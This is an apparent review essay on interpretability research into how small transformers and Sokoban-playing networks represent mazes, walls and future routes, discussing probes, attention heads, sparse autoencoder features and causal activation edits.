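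The two models also had different training objectives. The researchers trained hallway to predict every token of the sequence, including the list of connections, but trained jirpy to predict only the path. Training could therefore shape what jirpy computes about connections only through the effect on its path predictions.

### Nearby cells have similar embeddings

A transformer begins by turning each token into a vector, called its embedding. The tokens themselves don't show which cells are near each other, but Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that after training, cells close together on the grid tended to have nearby embeddings. This correlation held only for short distances.

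The closeness of tokens in the text could explain this, though they argue that it can't because the library shuffles the connections. Shuffling changes the order of the connections but keeps the two cells in each connection together, and those cells are always neighbours on the grid. Consecutive cells in a path are also neighbours. A model can learn the grid from which cells tend to appear together, and it has no other source of information about the grid.

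A more recent experiment supports the idea that prediction alone can produce spatial structure. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained small transformers on random walks that had to end at a fixed place after a fixed number of steps. The input was only the sequence of moves, without coordinates. To predict such a walk as well as possible, a model needs the walker's position and the number of steps left. A linear probe could recover the position, scaled by the number of steps taken, from the activations after the attention layer.

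In the maze transformers, the token for a given cell has the same embedding in every maze, whatever walls surround it. The embeddings can therefore represent the grid that all the mazes share, but a map of a particular maze's connections has to form in later layers, which combine information from different tokens.

### Reading the walls from one token

Ivanitskiy and colleagues looked for those connections by following an approach that Neel Nanda had used on a transformer trained on the board game Othello. They trained linear probes on the marker that opens the path. This is the last token of the prompt, so it can draw on the whole list of connections.

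A 6 by 6 maze needs 36 × 4 = 144 probes per layer, one for each side of each cell. All of them take the same vector as input, which in jirpy has 256 numbers. A wall between neighbouring cells has two probes, one from each side, and because the probes work independently, their predictions can contradict each other.

The probes were most accurate at layer 2 of jirpy and became less accurate in later layers. Five of the models in the team's sweep solved mazes well and had probe accuracies above 90%. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 2 in four of them and at layer 3 in the fifth. In models that solved mazes poorly, probe accuracy often peaked at a later layer and never exceeded 80%.

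It makes sense that the map should appear early, but not immediately. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, a post that set out the team's hypotheses in advance, predicted that a model would need at least two attention layers to take account of the connections. One layer can bring together the two cells of a connection at a single token, and a second can then gather these pairs from the whole list. With only one attention layer, the path marker could collect the cells but not which ones are connected.

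The map's location at the path marker is odder, because the model doesn't need to know the walls to predict the next token. Every path starts with the origin, which the prompt has already given. The map may be useful at later tokens, where the model can retrieve it through attention to choose its next steps, or it may be a by-product. The probes can't distinguish these possibilities, but blocking later tokens from attending to the marker would show whether the model's paths depend on what is stored there.

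### How good is 90%?

An accuracy above 90% is less impressive than it sounds because some walls are trivial to predict. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that the outer walls are always there, so a probe for one of them can be right every time by always predicting a wall. In a 6 by 6 maze, this applies to 24 of the 144 probes.

We can also work out roughly what the other 120 would score by guessing. A 6 by 6 grid has 60 pairs of neighbouring cells. If all the cells are connected and there are no loops, exactly 35 of these pairs have a passage between them and 25 have a wall. Always predicting an open passage inside the maze would therefore be right for 70 of the 120 inner probes. Together with the outer walls, that makes 94 out of 144, or 65%, with no information about the particular maze. (Mazes with fewer connections would give a different figure.)

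Without the outer walls, an overall accuracy of 90% becomes 88%, and 80% becomes 76%. At exactly 90%, about 14 of the 144 answers would be wrong in a typical maze. The paper's claim that one can "faithfully reconstruct the entire maze" from a single token is therefore a little overstated at the bottom of the range, though jirpy had the most accurate probes of any model in the sweep. In a maze without loops, one missing passage cuts the maze in two, so a few mistakes can matter a lot.

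A model could also beat 65% without a map. If the path marker just averaged the embeddings of all the tokens in the list, its vector would reflect how often each cell appears, which is the number of connections the cell has. A cell that appears four times has no walls, and an inner cell that appears once has three. A linear probe could use these counts to make better guesses, even though they don't show which neighbours a cell is connected to. This might account for some of the accuracy in the weaker models.

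Even an untrained transformer might do some of this averaging, since random weights usually spread its attention widely over the tokens. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review, describes studies in which probes recovered a significant amount of information from networks with random weights. Probe accuracy on a trained network is therefore more informative when compared with the accuracy on an untrained copy. Ivanitskiy and colleagues do not report this control.

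Their results contain two partial substitutes. They trained probes on checkpoints saved during training, and probe accuracy rose as the model learned, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the accuracy. They also probed hallway, which reads mazes in the same format, and found no clear linear map there. This comparison is weaker because hallway has a vector half as long as jirpy's and learned from different mazes.

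Memorization by the probes is less of a concern. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed testing for it by giving a probe arbitrary labels that it can learn only by memorizing them. A probe that does nearly as well on these as on the real labels reveals little about the network. According to Belinkov, linear probes tend to pass this test. In jirpy, each probe has only 256 weights, and the team measured accuracy over 15,000 mazes, far too many for such a small classifier to memorize.

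The larger objection, which applies to any probe, is that the network may not use the information the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes reliably recovered linguistic properties from language models that could not have used those properties for their task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that such information may be left over from earlier processing.

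The way jirpy was trained weakens this objection but does not answer it. Only the path predictions counted in training, so training would favor a map if it improved the paths, but not for helping to predict the list. However, a probe might not distinguish such a map from a by-product of some other useful computation. Ivanitskiy and colleagues left interventions to future work, and their poster lists as an open question whether the structures they found play a causal role. Spies and colleagues later ran experiments to try to answer this question.

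### Adjacency heads

The paper's other evidence concerns how a model finds the cells it can move to next. To pick out attention heads worth studying, Ivanitskiy and colleagues used direct logit attribution, which estimates how strongly the output of one head pushes the model towards the correct next token. For head $h$ in layer $l$, they calculated

$$C_{l,h} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(p,c)\in\mathcal{D}} \text{LayerNorm}\big(R_{l,h}(p)\big)\cdot\big(E(c) - r(c)\big).$$

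Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of prompts $p$ with their correct next tokens $c$, and $R_{l,h}(p)$ is the head's output, rescaled by LayerNorm as in the model. $E(c)$ is the embedding of the correct token, and $r(c)$ is the average embedding of all the other tokens. A high score means the head's output points towards the correct token rather than towards tokens in general. The score is correlational and doesn't show what would happen if the head were removed.

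One of the heads they then examined was head 3 in the last layer of hallway. They call it an adjacency head, and while the model writes a path, it attends mostly to tokens for cells one open step from the current cell. Across 200 samples, nearly all of its attention went to such cells, and some of the rest went to cells an odd number of steps away.

Colouring the grid like a chessboard explains the odd numbers. Each step changes the colour, and adjacent cells have different colours, so any path between them has an odd number of steps, even if a wall forces a long detour. The head mostly attends to neighbours with no wall in between, and the remaining attention is what we'd expect if it sometimes attends to a neighbour behind a wall.

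This is more than the team had expected from a single head. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* had predicted that heads would attend to all four neighbouring cells regardless of walls, and that a larger circuit would add the information about connections.

The adjacency head is in hallway, the model where the probes found no clear map. In this model, at least, a head can find the open neighbours without one. The two findings together therefore don't show that the transformer builds a map which the adjacency head then uses.

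It could do so by looking up the current cell in the list. To find the moves available from (0,1), it would find the connections that contain (0,1) and take the cell on the other side of each arrow. A person could use the list to follow a corridor in the same way, without drawing the maze. The team's earlier post describes a circuit for this kind of lookup. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also found a head in hallway, in the same layer as the adjacency head, that attends to recent occurrences of the current cell, which would be one part of such a lookup. The adjacency head can't be using this head's output, because heads in the same layer work in parallel.

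Attending to open neighbours also doesn't determine which one to move to. In a corridor, the current cell has at most two open neighbours, and after the first step one of them is the cell the path just left. In *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, the published version of the work, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2024) call the evidence for these heads preliminary and say only that the heads may play a role in computing valid paths.

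For jirpy, the evidence about neighbours comes from a different method, the tuned lens. Researchers train a linear transformation for each layer that estimates the final state of the residual stream from its state at that layer. The estimate shows which next token the model would predict if it stopped there. Ivanitskiy and colleagues applied this to 50 paths and compared the probability of all neighbouring cells with that of connected neighbours only. The connected ones became relatively more probable after layer 2, which is also where the probes decode the walls best. We would expect this if the model used its map from that layer on, but a direct lookup in the list could produce the same timing because it also needs about two layers of attention.

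### Does the map appear when the model learns to solve mazes?

If jirpy uses its map, the map should develop together with the ability to solve mazes. Ivanitskiy and colleagues checked this by training a new set of probes at successive points in jirpy's training. Jirpy's performance rose most sharply in the same periods that the map became decodable fastest. They compare this to grokking, in which a network's accuracy on new examples suddenly jumps during training. Earlier work had linked grokking to the formation of structured representations.

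They describe the match as suggestive but incomplete evidence that the map affects behaviour. The caution is justified because the map may improve the paths, or something else may improve both. For example, if jirpy learned at that point to combine the two cells of each connection, the walls would become easier to decode and direct lookup would become possible. Performance would then rise with probe accuracy even if the model never used the stored map.

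The hallway model's performance also improved during training, but a clear map never formed. The poster concludes that maps don't form in transformers that only need to follow paths. This fits the idea that a model builds a map when its task requires one, since choosing correctly at a fork depends on connections far from the current cell, while following a corridor doesn't. But forks aren't the only difference between the models, because jirpy is also eight times as large, was trained on more mazes, and learned only from the path. Training a copy of jirpy on forkless mazes, with everything else the same, would be a fairer test.

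Among the other models in the sweep, performance was only loosely related to having a decodable map. Some did well although the probes couldn't recover a map from them, but the very best also had a decodable map. The successful models without a decodable map may have stored the maze's connections in a form that a linear probe can't read, or at tokens other than those probed, or they may have managed without a map. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* found something similar in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, trained on the same walks as its transformers. The recurrent networks predicted the walks as well as the transformers did, but had no separate stage that represented the walker's position as clearly.

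A model can also perform badly when its map is good. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) studies a transformer trained on random routes through Manhattan. Earlier researchers had concluded from its illegal turns that its map was incoherent. Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate street map inside it, and traced most of the illegal turns to the model losing track of its position. Unlike the mazes, Manhattan's streets never change, so the model can store the map in its weights. Still, the result shows that we can't tell from jirpy's low score on 7 by 7 mazes whether its map fails there, though we could find out by probing for the walls of those larger mazes.

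Beckmann and colleagues also followed the separate abilities through training and found that the representations of legal moves and of the direction to the goal matured before the model could locate itself precisely. A maze transformer may go through similar stages, which a single curve for overall performance would not show. For instance, if the probes' accuracy rose with the share of legal steps but well before the choices at forks improved, jirpy's wrong choices there would probably not be due to a missing map.

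## Does the transformer use its map when it chooses a path?

Linear probes could recover most of a maze's walls from a single token in jirpy, but they couldn't show whether jirpy uses that information when it writes a path. Spies and colleagues tested this in newer models. They changed a maze connection in the model's internal representation, without changing the prompt, and checked whether the model then wrote a path that fit the altered maze.

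### Stan and Terry

The two models, nicknamed Stan and Terry, use different methods of giving a transformer the order of its tokens. Each was the best model that used its method in a large set of training runs.

| | Stan | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Position codes | learned | rotary |
| Layers | 6 | 6 |
| Attention heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
| Parameters | 19.2 million | 19.0 million |
| Mazes solved | 96.6% | 94.3% |

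With learned position codes, the model learns a separate vector for each position in the sequence and adds it to the embedding of the token at that position. Stan has 512 of these vectors with 512 numbers each, which accounts exactly for its 262,144 extra parameters.

Rotary codes add nothing to the residual stream. They act only inside the attention heads, where the weight on a token depends on how well its key vector $k$ matches the query vector $q$ of the token that attends to it. Terry rotates both vectors by an amount that depends on their tokens' positions. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, then

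$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k) = q\cdot(R_{n-m}\,k),$$

so the effect of position depends only on how far apart the two tokens are. "Three tokens back" means the same thing at the start of a long list as at the end.

Both models learned from 5 by 5 mazes in which every cell is reachable, and from 6 by 6 mazes with sparser connections. None of the mazes had loops.

### How a connection gets into one token

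The text uses four tokens for each connection: a cell, an arrow, another cell and a semicolon. The two cells are therefore three tokens and one token before the semicolon. Spies and colleagues found heads in the first layer that attend from each semicolon to both cells. Three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's do this. After the first layer, the semicolon that follows (4,4) ↔ (4,5) carries information about both cells, so a later layer can read the whole connection from one token. Some of the same researchers had earlier predicted this as the first of two steps in building a map.

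A head doesn't copy a cell's embedding $t_c$ unchanged. It multiplies the embedding by its own matrix, $W_{OV}^h$, and scales the result by its attention weight, $a_c^h$. Together, the heads add

$$\sum_{h,c} a_c^h\,W_{OV}^h\,t_c$$

to the semicolon's vector, where $h$ runs over the heads and $c$ over the two cells.

Stan's heads divide the grid like a chessboard, on which every connection joins one cell of each colour. Head 3 attends mainly to one colour and head 7 to the other, so each has one cell to fetch per connection, whichever order the cells come in. Head 5 splits its attention more often, and sometimes fills in for head 7. Spies and colleagues traced the pattern to two sources. In head 3, the semicolon's query matches the keys of one colour best, and the position codes favour tokens one or three places back. Terry's heads are less orderly, though they seem to attend more to one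 colour or the other within particular regions of the grid.

### One feature in Terry, two in Stan

To find out how each model represents the connections after this step, Spies and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on its residual stream just after the first layer. Each autoencoder had 2,048 features, of which about 21 were active at a time in Terry and 28 in Stan.

They checked the autoencoders by feeding the reconstructions back into the models. The average prediction error stayed at 8.18 in Terry and 6.35 in Stan. This is reassuring for Stan, because replacing the residual stream with zeros raised its error to 8.61. In Terry, zeros raised the error only to 8.52, so even a poor reconstruction would barely change this average. The models also behaved as before when they ran on the reconstructions, which is better evidence that the reconstructions were good.

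Spies and colleagues next looked for the features for each connection. Comparing mazes with and without the connection worked only some of the time, partly because changing a connection can also change the path, and thus the features related to the path. So they trained decision trees, classifiers that apply a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a certain feature is above some threshold. Each tree used the feature values at a semicolon to predict whether a particular connection was there. There were 10,000 examples per connection, half with the connection and half without.

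In Terry, a single feature encoded each connection almost perfectly. In Stan, the trees used two features for each connection, one specific to it and one, feature 1422, shared by every connection. A second autoencoder trained on Stan produced the same two-part code, so the pattern probably isn't an accident of one training run. Stan's specific feature for the connection between (4,4) and (4,5) is active whichever cell comes first in the text, as it should be in a map, since the passage runs both ways.

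These features match what the heads write. In Stan, the sum in the formula above points in much the same direction as the specific feature minus 0.6 times the shared one. Spies and colleagues chose 0.6 to get the best match, but they used the same number for all the connections, so the match is unlikely to be chance. They also replaced each head's output at the semicolon with its average over examples without the connection. In Stan, this changed the connection features in the same chessboard pattern as before. Terry's features changed too, but with no clear pattern.

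The decision trees search for one connection at a time, which partly brings back the assumptions about the map's form that sparse autoencoders were meant to avoid. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* describes a transformer trained on Sudoku solutions that organizes its information by rows, columns and boxes, where a human analyst would expect it to use individual cells. A maze transformer could similarly have features for junctions or whole corridors, which the trees would not have looked for. In both Stan and Terry, the most common kind of feature was spread out and hard to interpret.

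### Why earlier edits may have failed

Spies and colleagues think Stan's two-part code explains why edits based on linear probes failed in models with learned position codes. An edit along a probe's single direction would also change the shared feature, which every connection uses.

This is plausible, but the edits may also have failed because of where they were made. Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained their probes at the marker that opens the path, whereas the features in Stan and Terry are at the semicolons. If the failed edits also acted at the path marker, they may have changed a copy of the map that the model doesn't use. Training probes at the semicolons and editing both models along the probes' directions would test this. The edits should work in Terry but fail in Stan if the two-part code was the problem, and should have a good chance of working in both if the location was.

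### Opening a wall inside Terry

In the paper's worked example, the cells (1,2) and (1,3) are side by side, but the prompt lists no connection between them. Terry's feature for this connection is number 250. Spies and colleagues switched it on as follows:

1. They gave Terry the ordinary prompt and ran the first layer.
2. They used the autoencoder to turn the vector at each semicolon into feature values.
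3. At every semicolon, they set feature 250 to the highest value it had reached in a small sample of mazes.
4. They turned the features back into residual-stream vectors and let the other five layers run.

Inserting the reconstruction without changing any features did not change the path Terry output. With feature 250 turned on in the reconstruction, Terry output a path through the wall between (1,2) and (1,3).

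This result is much better evidence that the transformer uses its map than a probe's accuracy is. The new path has to join the invented passage to real ones, so the later layers must be using the feature as a connection they can combine with others. Damaging the network might also make it produce paths through walls, but is unlikely to make it produce the correct path for one particular altered maze.

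Spies and colleagues ran 200 examples for each connection and counted only those where the model's original path was correct. In Stan, switching on the specific feature worked in 35% of cases. The researchers give no percentages for Terry in the text, but they report that additions worked more often than removals.

A 35% success rate is far above chance if the count leaves out mazes where the new passage doesn't shorten the path. In the remaining mazes, the rate without an edit would be zero, because the original path was correct and so can't have used the missing passage. Stan's success rate might also rise with a more complete edit. The match with the heads' output suggests that a real connection raises the specific feature and lowers the shared one, whereas this edit changed only the specific feature.

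The edit is also unnatural because it marks the invented passage repeatedly. No semicolon belongs to a connection that isn't in the prompt, so Spies and colleagues switched the feature on at every semicolon. A 5 by 5 maze with every cell reachable and no loops has 24 connections, so the edit marks the invented passage 24 times instead of once, as for a real passage. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common edits often push activations outside the range a model normally produces, which may make the resulting explanations less faithful to how it normally works. That concern applies here, although the sensible paths suggest that the later layers can still work despite the repetition.

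The size of the edit also matters, since setting every feature to a fixed value of 10 was mostly less effective. For the connection between (4,4) and (4,5), the highest activation shown is 4.7 in Terry and 12.0 in Stan, so 10 is more than twice Terry's peak but below Stan's.

It is less clear whether the edited features amount to a map in the sense that interested Ivanitskiy and colleagues, who could read most of a maze from one token. Here, each semicolon holds only its own connection, which the prompt already lists and the first layer packs into that single token. The edit shows that Terry uses these packed connections, but not how. It might gather them all at the path marker before it starts the path, or look up the relevant ones at the semicolons at each step. Editing the connections at the path marker in a later layer, while leaving the semicolons unchanged, would help distinguish these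 possibilities.

### Is it harder to remove a passage than to add one?

Spies and colleagues were surprised that switching features on worked better than switching them off. They suggest that the model may rely more on the presence of connections than on their absence.

Only Terry's results provide evidence on the asymmetry. In a maze without loops, removing a passage on the route leaves no path to the target. A useful removal test therefore has to start with a maze that contains an extra connection, so that another route remains after the removal. The extra connection makes the prompt longer, and Stan can't solve mazes with more connections than it saw in training. It fails on these mazes before any edit, so all its removals fail too.

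Even in Terry, the two edits are unequal, because adding a connection switches its feature on at every semicolon, while removing one effectively changes the feature at only one semicolon. The feature is almost always exactly zero at the others. Some of the difference in the edits' effects may come from changing the feature in 24 places instead of one. Adding the connection at a single semicolon would be a fairer comparison.

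The suggested explanation also has a gap. If Terry relies on the presence of connections, erasing the only record of one should work very well. It would work badly if Terry had another record, and there are several candidates. The two cells' tokens are still in the prompt, separated only by the arrow, and later layers can attend to them directly. The first layer may also have written something about the connection at tokens that the edit doesn't touch. Such redundancy would make a connection hard to remove but not hard to add, since one added record may be enough. Similarly, zeroing channel 55 in the cheese policy did little, but writing one high value into it could redirect the mouse.

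A test for redundancy could switch off a connection's feature and also block later tokens from attending to the connection's two cells. If removing connections then worked as well as adding them, there would be no need to suppose that the model treats presence and absence differently.

### Why Stan can use an extra feature but not extra text

Stan fails when it is given an extra connection as text, but sometimes succeeds when the connection is added as a feature. Spies and colleagues attribute this difference to Stan's position codes. An extra connection in the text adds four tokens and moves everything after it to later positions. An extra feature changes numbers at existing tokens, so the prompt stays the same length.

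In a fully reachable 5 by 5 maze, the list always has 24 connections, or 96 tokens. If the opening marker is at position 0, the target is always at position 102 and the path marker at 104. Stan could learn to fetch the target partly from its position, which would never fail in these mazes. One extra connection moves the target to position 106, which held only path cells when Stan trained on these mazes. The sparser 6 by 6 mazes may have varied the positions somewhat, but apparently not enough for Stan to handle longer lists.

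Stan's first-layer heads also attend to the wrong tokens on long lists. In an example with a larger maze, they attend one and three tokens back until about position 100, then five and seven tokens back, to the cells of the previous connection. If they shift by exactly one connection throughout, each later semicolon records the previous connection and only the last connection in the list is lost. This wouldn't ruin most paths, and it starts too late to explain a failure with 25 connections, where the last semicolon is at position 100. The moved target and path seem a more likely cause, though Spies and colleagues don't test this.

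Terry has no trained vector for position 106 that could be wrong, and the relation between a semicolon and its two cells is the same anywhere in the list. Of the models Spies and colleagues trained, only those with rotary codes could solve any mazes with longer lists. Autoencoders seem to have a similar weakness. The post *understanding positional features in layer 0 saes* reports that autoencoders trained on a language model with learned position codes reconstruct its activations badly beyond the length they were trained on, while those for a model with rotary codes don't seem to. So even if Stan could solve the longer mazes, its autoencoder might not be reliable enough for the removal test.

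Spies and colleagues speculate that learned codes also cause the two-part code for connections, because Stan may not fully separate information about positions from its map. This makes sense, since learned codes enter the residual stream and rotary codes don't. But the comparison rests on one model of each kind, and Stan also has twice as many heads per layer. Testing several more models of each kind, all with the same number of heads, would show whether the pattern holds.

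Stan's additions are evidence, as claimed in the abstract, that models can reason about mazes with more active features than in their training mazes. The extension is small, though, because each edit adds only one connection. Adding two or three at once would show how far the ability goes.

### The target stays where it was

All these edits change connections. The target is still in the prompt, and after a successful edit the model goes to the same cell by another route, so Terry has not been retargeted. The edits to the cheese policy, by contrast, moved the apparent position of the cheese and left the walls alone. The poster by Ivanitskiy and colleagues listed retargeting towards different goals as an open question, and the work on Stan and Terry doesn't answer it.

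Replacing the target's embedding before the first layer wouldn't answer the question either, since that is the same as changing the prompt. A better experiment would run Terry on two prompts that differ only in their targets, then copy activations at the path marker from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. If Terry then produced a path to the second target while its prompt still contained the first, the copied activations would contain the information about the target that Terry uses.

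### Later experiments on related models

The closest experiments from 2026 use other models, so they support the general approach more than the particular findings about Stan and Terry. (Li and colleagues cite the work as showing that transformers build causal maps, but they don't repeat the edits.)

Beckmann and colleagues made the most similar edit, on their model of Manhattan taxi routes. They changed the model's representation of the taxi's location by subtracting the feature for one intersection and adding the feature for another. Both intersections were one move from the destination, but they required different moves. In 93.0% of 200 cases, the edited model chose the right move for the new intersection. It never did so without an edit, and did so in only 8.0% of cases when the edit used the features of random intersections. The researchers used the same 200 cases to compare edit strengths,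 so 93.0% may be slightly too high. Across 4,202 intersections, 94.0% of the features worked in more than half of their cases.

This result is cleaner than Stan's 35%, but the task was also easier, because the model had to choose only one move while Stan had to write a whole path. The edit also changed the taxi's position but not the streets or the destination.

*One Model, Two Roles* (2026) studies a recurrent transformer that solves mazes by using the same weights in two roles. The first role attends mostly to nearby cells, and the second attends more broadly. In tests of five separately trained models on 1,000 mazes, blocking the first role's attention to the surrounding 5 by 5 window almost eliminated correct solutions. Confining that role's attention to the window was nearly as harmful, with only 1.6% of mazes solved. The model therefore needs information from both nearby and distant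 cells. But almost any solver would fail without information about neighbouring cells, so this is weaker evidence for a map than an edit that changes the path as predicted.

Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, applied a similar combination of autoencoders, decision trees and edits to a transformer trained on Othello. The edits confirmed that features drive the model's predictions, but the features were harder to interpret in deeper layers. Simple rules about the game predicted 35.8% of the autoencoder's features almost perfectly in the first layer and 6.8% in the last. Terry's connection features also come from just after the first layer, where they would be easiest to find. The later layers, which turn connections into a path, may be much harder to interpret in the same way.

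## Do these networks hold a route before they follow it?

The edits to Terry's map changed the whole path Terry wrote, but they don't show whether the model determined that path before writing it or one step at a time.

I will say that a network holds a route if researchers can decode later moves from its activations before the agent makes them, and if editing those activations changes the path. A network with only a map, the target and the best next step doesn't qualify, because it doesn't represent the step after next.

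Both conditions can seem true when they aren't. In a maze without loops, the walls and the target fix the route, so a powerful enough probe could compute the route itself. Training the same kind of probe on the raw input is a useful check. If an experimenter edits only the next move, the agent lands on a different square and the rest of its path changes too, even if it never plans more than one step ahead. Changing a later move and leaving the next one alone is more informative. For example, if the planned moves are right, up, up and the experimenter edits the third, the agent should still go right and up before it leaves the original route.

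### Where the maze transformers go wrong

Ivanitskiy and colleagues didn't train probes for later moves, so the evidence about the models hallway and jirpy is mostly behavioural. To find out where the models make mistakes, the team gave them the correct path up to some point and checked the next token. They also let the models write whole paths. The table gives the results for 6 by 6 branching mazes without loops.

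| | hallway | jirpy |
|---|---|---|
| First step correct | 67.2% | 86.7% |
| Random step inside the path correct | 92.2% | 99.2% |
| Whole path reaches the target | 94.5% | 99.2% |
| Whole path obeys the walls | 37.5% | 84.0% |

The first step is the hardest for both models, partly for a reason unrelated to planning. At later steps the model can rule out the cell it has just left, which in a corridor leaves only one option. A 6 by 6 maze without loops has 35 passages, so a cell has 1.94 open neighbours on average. Picking one at random would be right at least 51% of the time, which is not far below Hallway's 67.2%.

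Jirpy wrote a perfect path in 82.4% of these mazes and failed in the other 17.6%. If the team used the same mazes for both measurements, Jirpy got the first step wrong in 13.3% of them, and after a correct first step it finished the path correctly about 95% of the time, even though it could meet more forks on the way. We'd expect this pattern from a model that works out a route at the start, sometimes wrongly, and then follows it. But a model that decides at each fork would show much the same pattern if the later forks were few or easy.

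Accuracy at different path lengths doesn't settle the question either. Jirpy's accuracy was roughly the same for short and long paths, as it would be if most errors came at the start. But the team's baseline, which follows corridors and chooses at random at forks, also had roughly the same accuracy for both.

The models' paths end on the target much more often than they obey the walls. At least 57% of hallway's paths must have gone through a wall to reach the target, based on the figures in the table. Jirpy does the same in mazes larger than those it was trained for. On 7 by 7 branching mazes, 98.4% of its paths reached the target but only 29.7% obeyed the walls. Every path in training ended at the target, so a model could learn to write the target's token before the closing marker regardless of where the path had got to.

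A model that goes through a wall may still have had a route. After a wrong turn in a maze without loops, the only legal way to the target is back, and the training paths never turn back, so the model has to write something unlike its training data. Jirpy broke through walls in 16.0% of the 6 by 6 mazes and got the first step wrong in 13.3%, which is consistent with this explanation.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also found a head in an early layer of hallway that attends to the marker that ends the target section of the prompt, whichever step the model is predicting. They suggest that a later head then attends to the token just before this marker, which is the target, and that the model uses it to choose at forks and to recognize the end of the path. They hadn't tested this by removing the head. If they are right, this explains how information about the target reaches the place where the model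 makes its choice, but it doesn't involve any of the cells on the way to the target.

### Does training on several steps at once help?

Next-token training may do little to teach a model to plan. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a star graph, where several arms lead out from a start node and only one reaches the target. During training, the model always sees the correct path so far. Once that path includes the first node of the right arm, the model can predict each later node by following the only edge available, so it fits most of the training data without learning to choose an arm.

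With two arms of five nodes, a model trained only to predict the next token stayed at 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, however much data the researchers used. When they also trained the model to predict one further token, it reached 100% with half a million examples.

Hallway's mazes pose nearly the same task, because they have no forks and the only decision comes at the start. On them, hallway got 71.5% of first steps right and 97.3% of steps inside the path. Huang and colleagues also tried binary trees, which branch at every node, and next-token training began to work there. This may be part of the reason jirpy, which trained on mazes with forks, is better at first steps in branching mazes.

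*Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues, 2024) tests a stronger version of this idea on mazes made with the maze-dataset library's method. The training method hides a random share of the tokens, from none to all, and the model predicts the hidden tokens from the rest. The model therefore practises predicting cells many steps ahead, and predicting earlier cells in the path from later ones. The table gives the share of new mazes for which 8-million-parameter models, trained on 100,000 mazes, wrote exactly the shortest path.

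| Maze size | Next-token training | Multi-step training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 by 10 | 45.2% | 100% |
| 15 by 15 | 24.4% | 100% |
| 20 by 20 | 20.6% | 100% |
| 30 by 30 | 18.8% | 93.8% |

The gap is very large, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method because the models' architectures also differ. The multi-step models have an encoder, which reads the maze before a decoder writes the path, whereas the next-token models have only a decoder. Nolte and colleagues chose the decoder-only design because it worked better for next-token training, so the comparison is fair to that method.

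These results, too, measure accuracy. Both kinds of model write one token at a time when tested, so a multi-step model might hold a full route or might just be very good at finding the next step.

Huang and colleagues studied a much smaller model, a simplified two-layer transformer, on a graph with two arms of three nodes. In one example, the prompt lists the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, then gives 0 as the end and 3 as the start. The correct path is 3, 6, 0. With multi-step training, the first layer attends to the end node, 0. The second layer then finds the edge leading into 0, which is 6→0, and the model outputs 6. Multi-step training makes this method easier to learn because it adds a prediction made directly from the first layer, which trains that layer to fetch the end node. Under next-token training, the first layer showed no such pattern.

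This isn't yet a route representation, because in a three-node path the node before the target is also the next step, so the model never needs any later move except the target. Tracing backwards would be more interesting on longer paths, where the model would have to find the last moves before the first. Huang and colleagues report similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer on graphs with five arms of five nodes. Attention patterns alone are correlational evidence, and showing that the model's first step depends on a later node would require editing that node.

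*Thinking into the Future* (2026) makes the lookahead more explicit. It trains the model to look ahead in latent tokens, which are extra positions where the model computes without writing anything. The tests include mazes from the maze-dataset library. The model outperformed comparison models that had the same number of dummy tokens, so the gains seem to come from more than the extra computation. If such a model does hold a route, the latent tokens would be an obvious place to look for it.

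### Decoding future moves in Sokoban

The best evidence that networks hold a route before they follow it comes from those that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. Looking ahead therefore matters much more than in a maze, where a wrong turn only wastes time.

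The networks use the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) design, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A DRC network here has three convolutional layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move, with each pass called a tick. Unlike the cheese policies, it keeps activations from one move to the next, so it could store a route and use it later. It is trained model-free, meaning it isn't given a model of how the game works.

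Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never". They trained linear probes on the 32 activations at that square's position in a layer, so each probe had only 160 weights.

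The "never" value matters because a network that computed only the best move from each square could have a direction for every square, including many that the agent will never visit. The probes have to pick out the squares on the agent's future path. Most squares are "never", so Bush and colleagues used a score that gives equal weight to all five values. Probes trained on the network did far better on this score than probes trained on the raw board. Enlarging the network probes to include neighbouring positions helped very little, so the network seems to store each square's future at the matching place in its layers.

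The decoded arrows usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over the 15 extra ticks of computation. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from this extra time only once the probes could decode its future moves well.

To test whether the agent uses this information, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction at squares on the short route and the appropriate arrow direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each kind, along with those for edits of similar size in random directions.

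| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits to the agent's route worked about 30% of the time, but their success rate varied widely between sets of random directions. Almost any disturbance on the short route may sometimes send the agent the other way. The box results in the third layer are more convincing, because random edits there almost never worked.

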